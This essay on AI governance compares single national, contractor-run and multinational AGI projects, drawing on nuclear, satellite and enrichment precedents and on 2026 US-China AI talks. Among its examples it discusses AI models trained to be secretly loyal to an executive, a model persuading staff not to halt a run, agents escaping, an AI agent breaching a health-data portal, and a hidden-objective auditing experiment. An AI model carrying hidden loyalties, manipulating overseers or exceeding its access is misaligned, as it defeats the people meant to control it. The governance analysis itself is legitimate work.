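The clearest pattern is that safety suffered when the people who wanted the work to continue also controlled the inspectors. This was true of the weapons plants and Chernobyl, and largely true of the Minerals Management Service. Three Mile Island showed that an independent regulator isn't enough. The Navy managed without an outside regulator, but its engineers understood the reactors and ships' captains couldn't overrule them.

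Good safety records also depended on bad news reaching people who could act on it. Rickover's representatives and INPO's malfunction reports passed on such news, while the warnings from Ignalina and Davis-Besse did not lead to action. Either a ministry or a company can set up such a system. People running a secret project will find it harder to learn from others, because they can't freely describe their accidents and outsiders can't point out what they missed.

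Three Mile Island had a containment building around its reactor and Chernobyl had nothing comparable, which explains part of the difference between the two accidents. American regulators could demand such a building because engineers could calculate roughly how much pressure it had to withstand. Bacteriologists likewise understood anthrax long before 1979, and oil companies had been dealing with blowouts for a century. An AI regulator can require isolated machines, but nobody can yet calculate how strong that isolation has to be for a model more capable than any before it. Independence would still help such a regulator stop a run that worried it, but wouldn't help it work out which runs are dangerous.

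### Laboratories that contractors run

The model most often proposed for a government AI project is probably the contractor-operated laboratory, in which the government owns the site and a company or university employs the staff. In 1943 the US Army hired the University of California to run Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. It also hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run Hanford for a fee of one dollar. The army needed thousands of specialists faster than the civil service could recruit them. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the arrangement after the war, and the Department of Energy inherited it.

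The US Department of Energy (DOE) sets a laboratory's mission and budget, reimburses its costs and pays the contractor a fee that partly depends on performance. The contractor hires the staff and can pay them more than civil servants earn. When the contract ends, DOE can choose another contractor. Most staff usually stay, as they did when a new contractor took over Los Alamos in 2018.

In an AI version of this arrangement, the government would own the chips and the weights and decide which training runs to start and which models to release. The contractor's engineers would still watch the monitors and respond to alarms. Contractor jobs would probably attract more researchers than civil-service jobs, though the laboratory couldn't offer shares.

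A contractor that runs a nuclear site for the US government has fairly little to lose from an accident. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in New Mexico, because staff had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The leak exposed about 20 workers to small amounts of radiation and closed the store for nearly three years. The Department of Energy withheld about 90% of the contractor's fee for the year, more than $50 million, but taxpayers paid hundreds of millions to reopen the store. The government also promises to cover its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents. A contractor running an AI laboratory would probably ask for the same protection.

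Supervision is difficult too. GAO put DOE's management on its list of high-risk programmes in 1990 because of poor oversight of contractors, and the clean-up programme is still on it. A newer type of clean-up contract has not consistently made costs more reliable or work faster, according to Law360's *GAO Finds Flaws With DOE's Nuclear Cleanup Contract Model*. At the weapons sites, roughly 2,000 federal employees oversee more than 60,000 contractor staff, so officials often have to rely on what contractors tell them.

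Yet contractors also ran the two laboratories that designed the Navy's reactors. Rickover employed engineers who could check the contractors' calculations and reject their designs. A government that wanted a similar result in AI would have to hire people who could run a frontier laboratory, and would compete for them with the developers and its own contractor.

Those officials would still work for an agency that wanted the model finished. In 1988, Congress tried to correct this problem at the weapons sites by creating the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board can inspect the sites and publish recommendations, but it can't close a plant, and the energy secretary can reject its advice. Its recommendations take weeks or months to write, which is too slow for an incident like the Hugging Face attack. A board for an AI laboratory would need its own staff on site, with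 the authority to stop a run immediately.

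## Is one government project safer than several competing companies?

The number of frontier AI projects is a separate question from who owns them. A state can own rival projects. In 1952 the American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly so that its designers would compete with those at Los Alamos. A private company could also end up with the only frontier project if its competitors ran out of money. However, most plans for merging the American developers would put the government in charge.

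Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues against the view that rising training costs make a merger inevitable. If AI earned $300 billion a year and a frontier project cost $100 billion, two projects that split the revenue would each make a profit of $50 billion. There would be room for only one if each project cost more than half the total revenue. Antitrust law also works against a private monopoly. A company whose models had automated AI research might still pull far ahead. To limit such a lead, Forethought suggests requiring the company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one.

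### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also warned that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as reported in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

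By December 2026 the president had a task force on superintelligence but no project to build it. Aschenbrenner's forecast has two years left. He predicted that the leaks would happen by June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because a successful theft may leave no public evidence. He runs an investment firm focused on AGI, so he has a financial interest in people believing AGI is close.

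Aschenbrenner trusts the American state with this power because its checks and balances "have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). For most of that time, a president who wanted to break the law needed many people's help.

### How a government could set one up

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a single government project in detail without taking a position on whether the United States should have one. The president could use the Defense Production Act to claim scarce computing power for the project, though it is disputed whether the act allows this. The government wouldn't have to outlaw rival runs, because OpenAI and Google couldn't get enough chips for a frontier run of their own. They could keep their shareholders and continue with smaller models. The act wouldn't stop a Chinese developer with its own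 chips.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian-led board of technical experts, chosen much like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike the nuclear board, the new board could stop the engineers from proceeding. They would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before and after pretraining, before using the model internally and before giving it access to more systems. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time.

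Any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once. A designated officer would carry out the order, and the project would keep that officer away from the model so that it couldn't talk them out of halting the run. Staff might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and the board would have the final say on restarting. Under this rule, a single worried engineer at OpenAI could have stopped the test run on 27 June, even if the colleagues on call disagreed. A saboteur could also stop a run, but only briefly.

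The engineers would report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computation, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, the American system for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A separate office would track Chinese progress, so that the people building the model couldn't exaggerate that progress to justify hurrying.

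These rules might stop the project altogether. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's, and she accepts that long pauses are likely. A government that had just taken over the industry's chips to beat China would find such pauses hard to accept, and so would have a strong reason to weaken the board.

### Would a merger slow the work down?

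Merging the American developers would end the race between them, but teams inside the project could still compete for chips and promotion. A merger would also end the useful side of competition, in which companies scrutinise one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Forethought thinks regulation could reduce the worst of the racing without a merger.

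A simple argument for having fewer projects is that each one is another chance to lose control of a model. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would is about 23%. But the companies use similar methods, so their failures probably wouldn't be independent. If they would all fail in the same circumstances, five projects would be hardly more dangerous than one. A single government project's risk could also exceed 5%, because no competitor would be looking for its mistakes.

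Merging the companies into one project could speed up the work by pooling their chips. If five companies had equal fleets, the project would have five times the computing power of each, and frontier training runs have grown by about that factor every year since 2020. The merger would therefore provide a one-time gain of roughly one year's growth. The gain would be smaller if the machines were too far apart to train one model together, or if the project kept serving the companies' customers. Bureaucracy and the loss of independent ideas would also slow the project down.

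Speed isn't necessarily bad for safety. Forethought points out that a country with a longer lead can pause for longer near the end, when the models become dangerous. Suppose the leading American company is 30 months from that point and the leading Chinese developer is 36 months away. The table shows how a merger might change the lead.

| What happens | American time | Chinese time | American lead |
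|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 30 months | 36 months | 6 months |
| Merger saves a fifth of the time | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| China merges its developers too, with the same saving | 24 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| Merger adds a tenth to the American time | 33 | 36 | 3 |
| Merger adds a tenth, and China's saves a fifth | 33 | 28.8 | China leads by 4.2 |

The lead grows only if the merger works and China doesn't respond. If both countries save the same fraction of their time, the lead shrinks and both reach the danger sooner. Nobody has good evidence about which scenario is most realistic, but Forethought expects China to speed up. It also suspects that a government that justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to use its lead to pause.

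Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race gives clearer support for merging teams, though the benefit can nearly disappear if the remaining teams become more hostile to each other.

### One target for spies

Security is probably the best argument for a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report's finding that stopping a well-resourced state from stealing model weights may be impossible without the government's help. One project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on each.

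However, the government could also protect several companies, or make them protect themselves, and a single national project would be a more tempting target. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and criminals than from China, which has the resources to try harder.

The Manhattan Project was centralised, secret and heavily guarded, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. A spy at one of five AI companies could steal only that company's secrets, though one company's model weights might be all a rival state needs.

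### Why a race between states may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises behind Aschenbrenner's project but argue that they are reasons against it. The premises are that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and know this.

If an American project could produce an AI capable of defeating a rival's army, China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their survival. It would be too large to hide, and they might attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding a nuclear war. An accident would also be worse, because the AI could presumably defeat its owner's army too. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans.

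Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a government scores mutual restraint at 8, racing alone at 6, both racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 8p on average and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above one half, so reliable inspection could prevent the race.

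The conclusion holds only if a government values racing alone less than mutual restraint. If it scored racing alone at 9, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do. A country's citizens might prefer restraint while its leaders, who would control the new machine, preferred to win. Katzke and Futerman's third danger, the concentration of power, could therefore help cause the race as well as result from it.

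Their argument also applies only to people who share Aschenbrenner's premises. If AI improves military power gradually and rivals can keep up, there is less reason to start a project or to attack one.

A superintelligence project may not be as easy to distinguish from civilian AI as they think. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that inspectors can detect physical traces of enriched uranium, but would find none in a data centre to tell a forbidden computation from a permitted one. She proposes developing chips that report or refuse certain computations, which could take several years to design and install. A single project would at least give inspectors fewer sites to visit, but an attacker would also have fewer sites to bomb.

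### Who could refuse an unlawful order?

American soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are clearly criminal. Refusals can decide whether a coup succeeds. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let someone seize power without the help of soldiers and officials. A president could replace them with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could train models to be secretly loyal to her. Or a small group could keep the best AI capabilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy to itself. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a coup would not require automating the whole army.

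An executive who had replaced most of the researchers with AI could tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them controlled military equipment. In April 2025, Forethought judged that this would be very hard to do unnoticed with the models of the time, but expected it to get easier as AI took over research.

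A private chief executive could also try to build a hidden loyalty into an AI model. A single project makes this more dangerous because nobody outside it would know enough to find the loyalty, and the AI tools that auditors used might share it. With several developers, the army could buy from more than one and use one company's models to check another's.

Employees of a single project would also have less power to refuse. OpenAI's staff could threaten to join Microsoft in 2023, but an engineer who quit the only frontier project would have to give up frontier work. Similarly, Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company with other customers. But one person's refusal rarely stops a project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't building a bomb, and the work continued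 without him.

Forethought wants developers to train AI models to refuse illegal orders. That is easy to require when an order is obviously criminal, but in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and the model would have to choose between them. Generals may also object to a weapon that can refuse their orders, just as the Pentagon objected to Claude's limits.

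One secure project might also delay the spread of AI that can carry out serious cyberattacks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, argues that other developers will soon match Anthropic's Mythos model and that open models eventually will too. It would then take fewer people to disrupt a country by attacking its computer systems. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, so this danger is not equivalent to that of a president with an obedient army.

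### Optimists and pessimists both object

Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that merging the companies' projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for more control over the models.

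Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the risk is much higher. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They still oppose a national project, as their ratings of four possible futures show.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
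|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher think a national project would be better than today's arrangement at keeping dangerous models from terrorists, worse at preventing war and tyranny, and no better at preventing loss of control. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They still suggest that the case for one national project depends less on how dangerous AI is than on whether the government would use its control to slow AI development, and Barnett and Scher assume it would race instead.

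### Which safeguards has anyone tried?

Forethought and Hastings-Woodhouse both want safeguards if a government goes ahead with a single project. No state has run a frontier AI project, so the safeguards are untested in that setting, though most have some precedent.

| Safeguard | Closest precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent overseers | Inspectors general inside federal agencies, and Congress's auditor | They investigate and report but can't stop the work |
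| Consent of the legislature | Congress's laws on civilian nuclear power | Only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project |
| Published rules for the model's conduct | OpenAI and Anthropic publish such rules | A secret military model could follow different ones |
| Access for outside auditors | METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI | The company decided how much they could see |
| Any worker can stop the work | Toyota's assembly lines | Stopping a car factory for a few minutes costs far less |
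| Several people must approve the use of military AI | Two-person rules for handling nuclear weapons | The president alone can order a nuclear strike |

Overseers are of little use if the person they oversee can remove them. In January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the AI project, whom a president could dismiss in the same way. The board she proposes would be stronger because its refusal would have legal force, but a president could still try to replace its members.

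There is better evidence that auditors can help. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A secret loyalty designed by a more capable AI could be much harder to detect than this objective, which was planted in a fairly simple model. But the experiment shows why Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the inside of the model as well as its answers.

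Forethought also wants members of all major parties in Congress to know what the models can do, and several independent groups to have access to the most powerful ones. Such access would make secrets harder to keep, and keeping secrets is the best reason for having a single project. The project could also withdraw this access more easily than a competing company could stop selling its best models, because it would have no competitors to lose customers to.

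A government could centralise only part of the work. In one of Forethought's suggestions, a public project would do the pretraining and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In another, the companies would keep training their own models but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. Several companies could then check one another's work, and the central body could still stop them all.

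## Could several countries own the training runs together?

A national body that approves training runs answers to one country's voters, but the harm from those runs can cross borders. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australians don't elect the American officials who could restrain OpenAI, and they would have had no more say if the agent had come from a US federal laboratory.

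Suppose a training run earns its owner $20 billion and does harm that falls equally on everyone in the world. If the owner is a government that counts only harm to its own citizens, it will accept more total harm the fewer citizens it has.

| Who owns the run and counts the harm | Share of the world's people | Approves unless total harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 4.2% | $476 billion |
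| The United States, Canada, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia | About 14% | $143 billion |
| All countries | 100% | $20 billion |

Adding partners makes the owner more careful only if the partners can influence the decision. If the United States decides alone for the alliance, the limit may be $476 billion again.

### Four designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. They would first train one frontier model together as a pilot. If that went well, they would build larger clusters and bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership.

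Belfield ranks this partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities, by his own judgement. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peace, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race, second for security, and last for feasibility. Companies come first only for feasibility, since their projects already exist. A national project ranks first for security but last for peace, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. One of his reasons for ranking companies lower on safety is that, unlike a national or allied project, they don't have to account for the harm their projects do to others.

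Whether the allied project would take harm to all its members into account depends on how they make decisions. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes that depend partly on money, but these could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. A partner's threat to leave matters if the project needs what that partner supplies. Taiwan, for example, makes the most advanced chips, but it depends on American protection from China, so it would hesitate to leave over a safety test.

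Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic key. If each ally held a key, any one of them could prevent a run from starting.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China pool their chips, researchers and data to train their own frontier models. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight. Members might get access in proportion to what they contributed. The blueprint sets no voting rule and lets the founders decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

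The countries would start far behind the United States. In October 2025 the other G7 countries had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The EU plans five centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford, but they concede that keeping up would probably take much more investment. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. The project would also need American chips, so the US government could limit its growth.

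The blueprint aims mainly for independence rather than restraint. The partnership would add a competitor to the race, which usually makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership wouldn't have to pursue short-term profit, and that other developers would behave better if they had to compete with it for researchers who care about safety.

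Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go furthest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They propose a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with member states banning everyone else from developing it. The ban would end the race if it held. They deliberately don't address whether governments would agree to a ban or how governments would enforce it.

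The fourth design copies CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where states share machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone. Belfield thinks CERN is a poor model for frontier training because AI has far more military value than particle physics and spies have more reason to steal it. A laboratory like CERN would be better suited to safety research on models behind the frontier.

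| Design | Who decides on runs | Who gets the benefits | Runs outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, after consulting partners | Partners, but the United States first | Might join later or lose access to the best chips |
| Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint | Managers under members' oversight | Members, perhaps according to contributions | Continue |
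| MAGIC | The consortium | All member states | Banned if they involve advanced AI |
| A laboratory like CERN | A council of member states | Potentially everyone, if it publishes its results | Continue |

All four give the decision to governments or people they appoint, whereas Bostrom's global share sale would spread ownership among investors.

### Satellites, uranium and particles

States have jointly owned expensive technology before, under very different voting rules.

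| Organisation | Shares | Votes | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, communications satellites, from 1964 | The American company Comsat began with 61% | Weighted by share | Members could withdraw |
| Urenco, uranium enrichment, from 1970 | A third each for British, Dutch and German owners | The three governments must agree unanimously | Britain announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell, but no sale followed |
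| CERN, from 1954 | Members pay roughly according to national income | One per country | Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983 |

Unlike most countries, the United States could launch satellites in 1964, but it needed ground stations abroad for a global telephone network. Other countries joined because joining gave them access to the network much sooner than building their own satellites would have. Important decisions needed votes worth 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so Comsat, the largest member, could block a proposal but couldn't pass one alone. Later members could take up to 17% of the shares, which would still have left Comsat with 50.6%.

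Intelsat's European members wanted more influence and more contracts for their own industries. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped any one member's share of the vote at 40%. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network. Intelsat shows that a leading country will share ownership, and later give up its majority, when it needs something from its partners.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each had centrifuge programmes and didn't want to depend on America for nuclear fuel. West Germany's neighbours would also have been alarmed if it had enriched uranium alone. Under the three countries' treaty, a committee of their governments supervises their joint enrichment company and must agree before the company shares its technology. The company's managers make the commercial decisions. In Belfield's similar comparison for AI, a central project would make the model as an enrichment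 plant makes fuel, and licensed organisations in each country would adapt it under supervision.

CERN's founders wanted a machine that would keep European physicists from leaving for America. They could easily agree to share because CERN's convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. CERN is also much cheaper than frontier AI. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 would cover CERN's annual budget of around 1.4 billion Swiss francs for more than two decades.

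### The plan to own the atom

The closest precedent for MAGIC is a failed American plan for nuclear energy. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee doubted that inspectors could stop countries from using their own plants to make weapons, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. Under the plan, only the authority could own such plants, so any national plant would be a violation and nobody would have to prove what it was for.

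Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, adding that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and was already building its own. It also objected to foreign control of its industry and expected the Americans and their friends to have a majority in the authority. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

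The two governments couldn't agree on who should give up their advantage first. An AI consortium would have the same problem if American companies kept their best models until inspections in China had begun. Unlike Intelsat and CERN, it would also need outsiders to obey a ban.

### Would it be too slow, too leaky or too generous?

CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. A frontier AI project that took 14 years would be far out of date by the time it was ready. Abecassis and colleagues hope to avoid such delays by having governments set the goals and leave daily decisions to managers. Belfield's model for sharing costs and access is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners pay different amounts for different rights. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

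A slow decision may be welcome when the partners are considering whether to start a dangerous run, but not when agents have already escaped. The partners could therefore use different rules for starting and stopping. Suppose each of five governments has an independent 50% chance of recognising a warning and acting on it. If a majority must agree to stop the run, it stops half the time. If any one government can stop it, it stops about 97% of the time. Letting any one government stop the run would also cause more false alarms, and a member could use a stop as a bargaining chip, so the others might need the power to restart the run after a review.

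Adding partners also means more people could leak secrets. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor on Urenco's centrifuges, took designs to Pakistan and used them in its bomb programme. Belfield would put the partnership's clusters in the United States and have American agencies guard them. That might stop a thief, but it would also let the American government seize the machines or lock its partners out. Keeping copies of the weights in several countries would reduce that danger but give spies more targets.

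Urenco supplies its plant in New Mexico with centrifuges but does not share how to make them. Members of an AI project could similarly use the model remotely without holding the weights, though the host would still control their access.

The partners would also want to know what everyone else was training. Belfield suggests sending unpredictable challenges to random chips, which would answer late or not at all if someone was secretly using them for a training run. He also notes that many steps in making advanced chips are each controlled by one to three companies, so those companies' governments could withhold chips from countries that refuse inspection. That leverage weakens as China learns to make its own chips. MAGIC depends much more on catching outsiders than Belfield's partnership does, because the partnership can still produce a model if an outsider cheats.

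The leading country may see no reason to share. Belfield argues that allies could help the United States pay for clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That argument has weakened since he wrote, because investors have been willing to finance commitments of that size by companies such as Anthropic. The need for foreign chips and chip-making machines is a better reason to share. Sharing could also reassure China. A joint project would have to tell its members when a run was starting and how much computation it would use, so it would be harder to hide than a national one. The members could pass some of that information to Beijing without giving away the model.

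### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Governments can own dangerous work jointly or agree to limit it, and they can do either without the other. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Urenco treaty, which created a jointly owned business, on 4 March 1970. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricted who could have nuclear weapons, came into force the next day. The US-China talks of 2026 concern limits and warnings, and neither government has proposed owning a training run with the other.

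China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly the same, except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

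Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. These notifications would help a foreign victim trace an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they wouldn't give the victim's government a right to stop future attacks.

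Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement covers how armies use finished models but does not cover training.

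Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. These could eventually include limits on training runs, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same appearance he said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November.

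The United States and China are still competing for the lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a permanent second place in a joint project. Trump, for his part, doesn't want to share the American lead.

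The United States and China are also each gathering partners. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains with 26 signatories, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members. Neither group trains frontier models together. Pax Silica includes Japan, South Korea and Australia, all on Belfield's list of possible partners, but it is non-binding. Within days of signing the latest Pax Silica declaration, Australia agreed to hold its own talks with China on AI safety.
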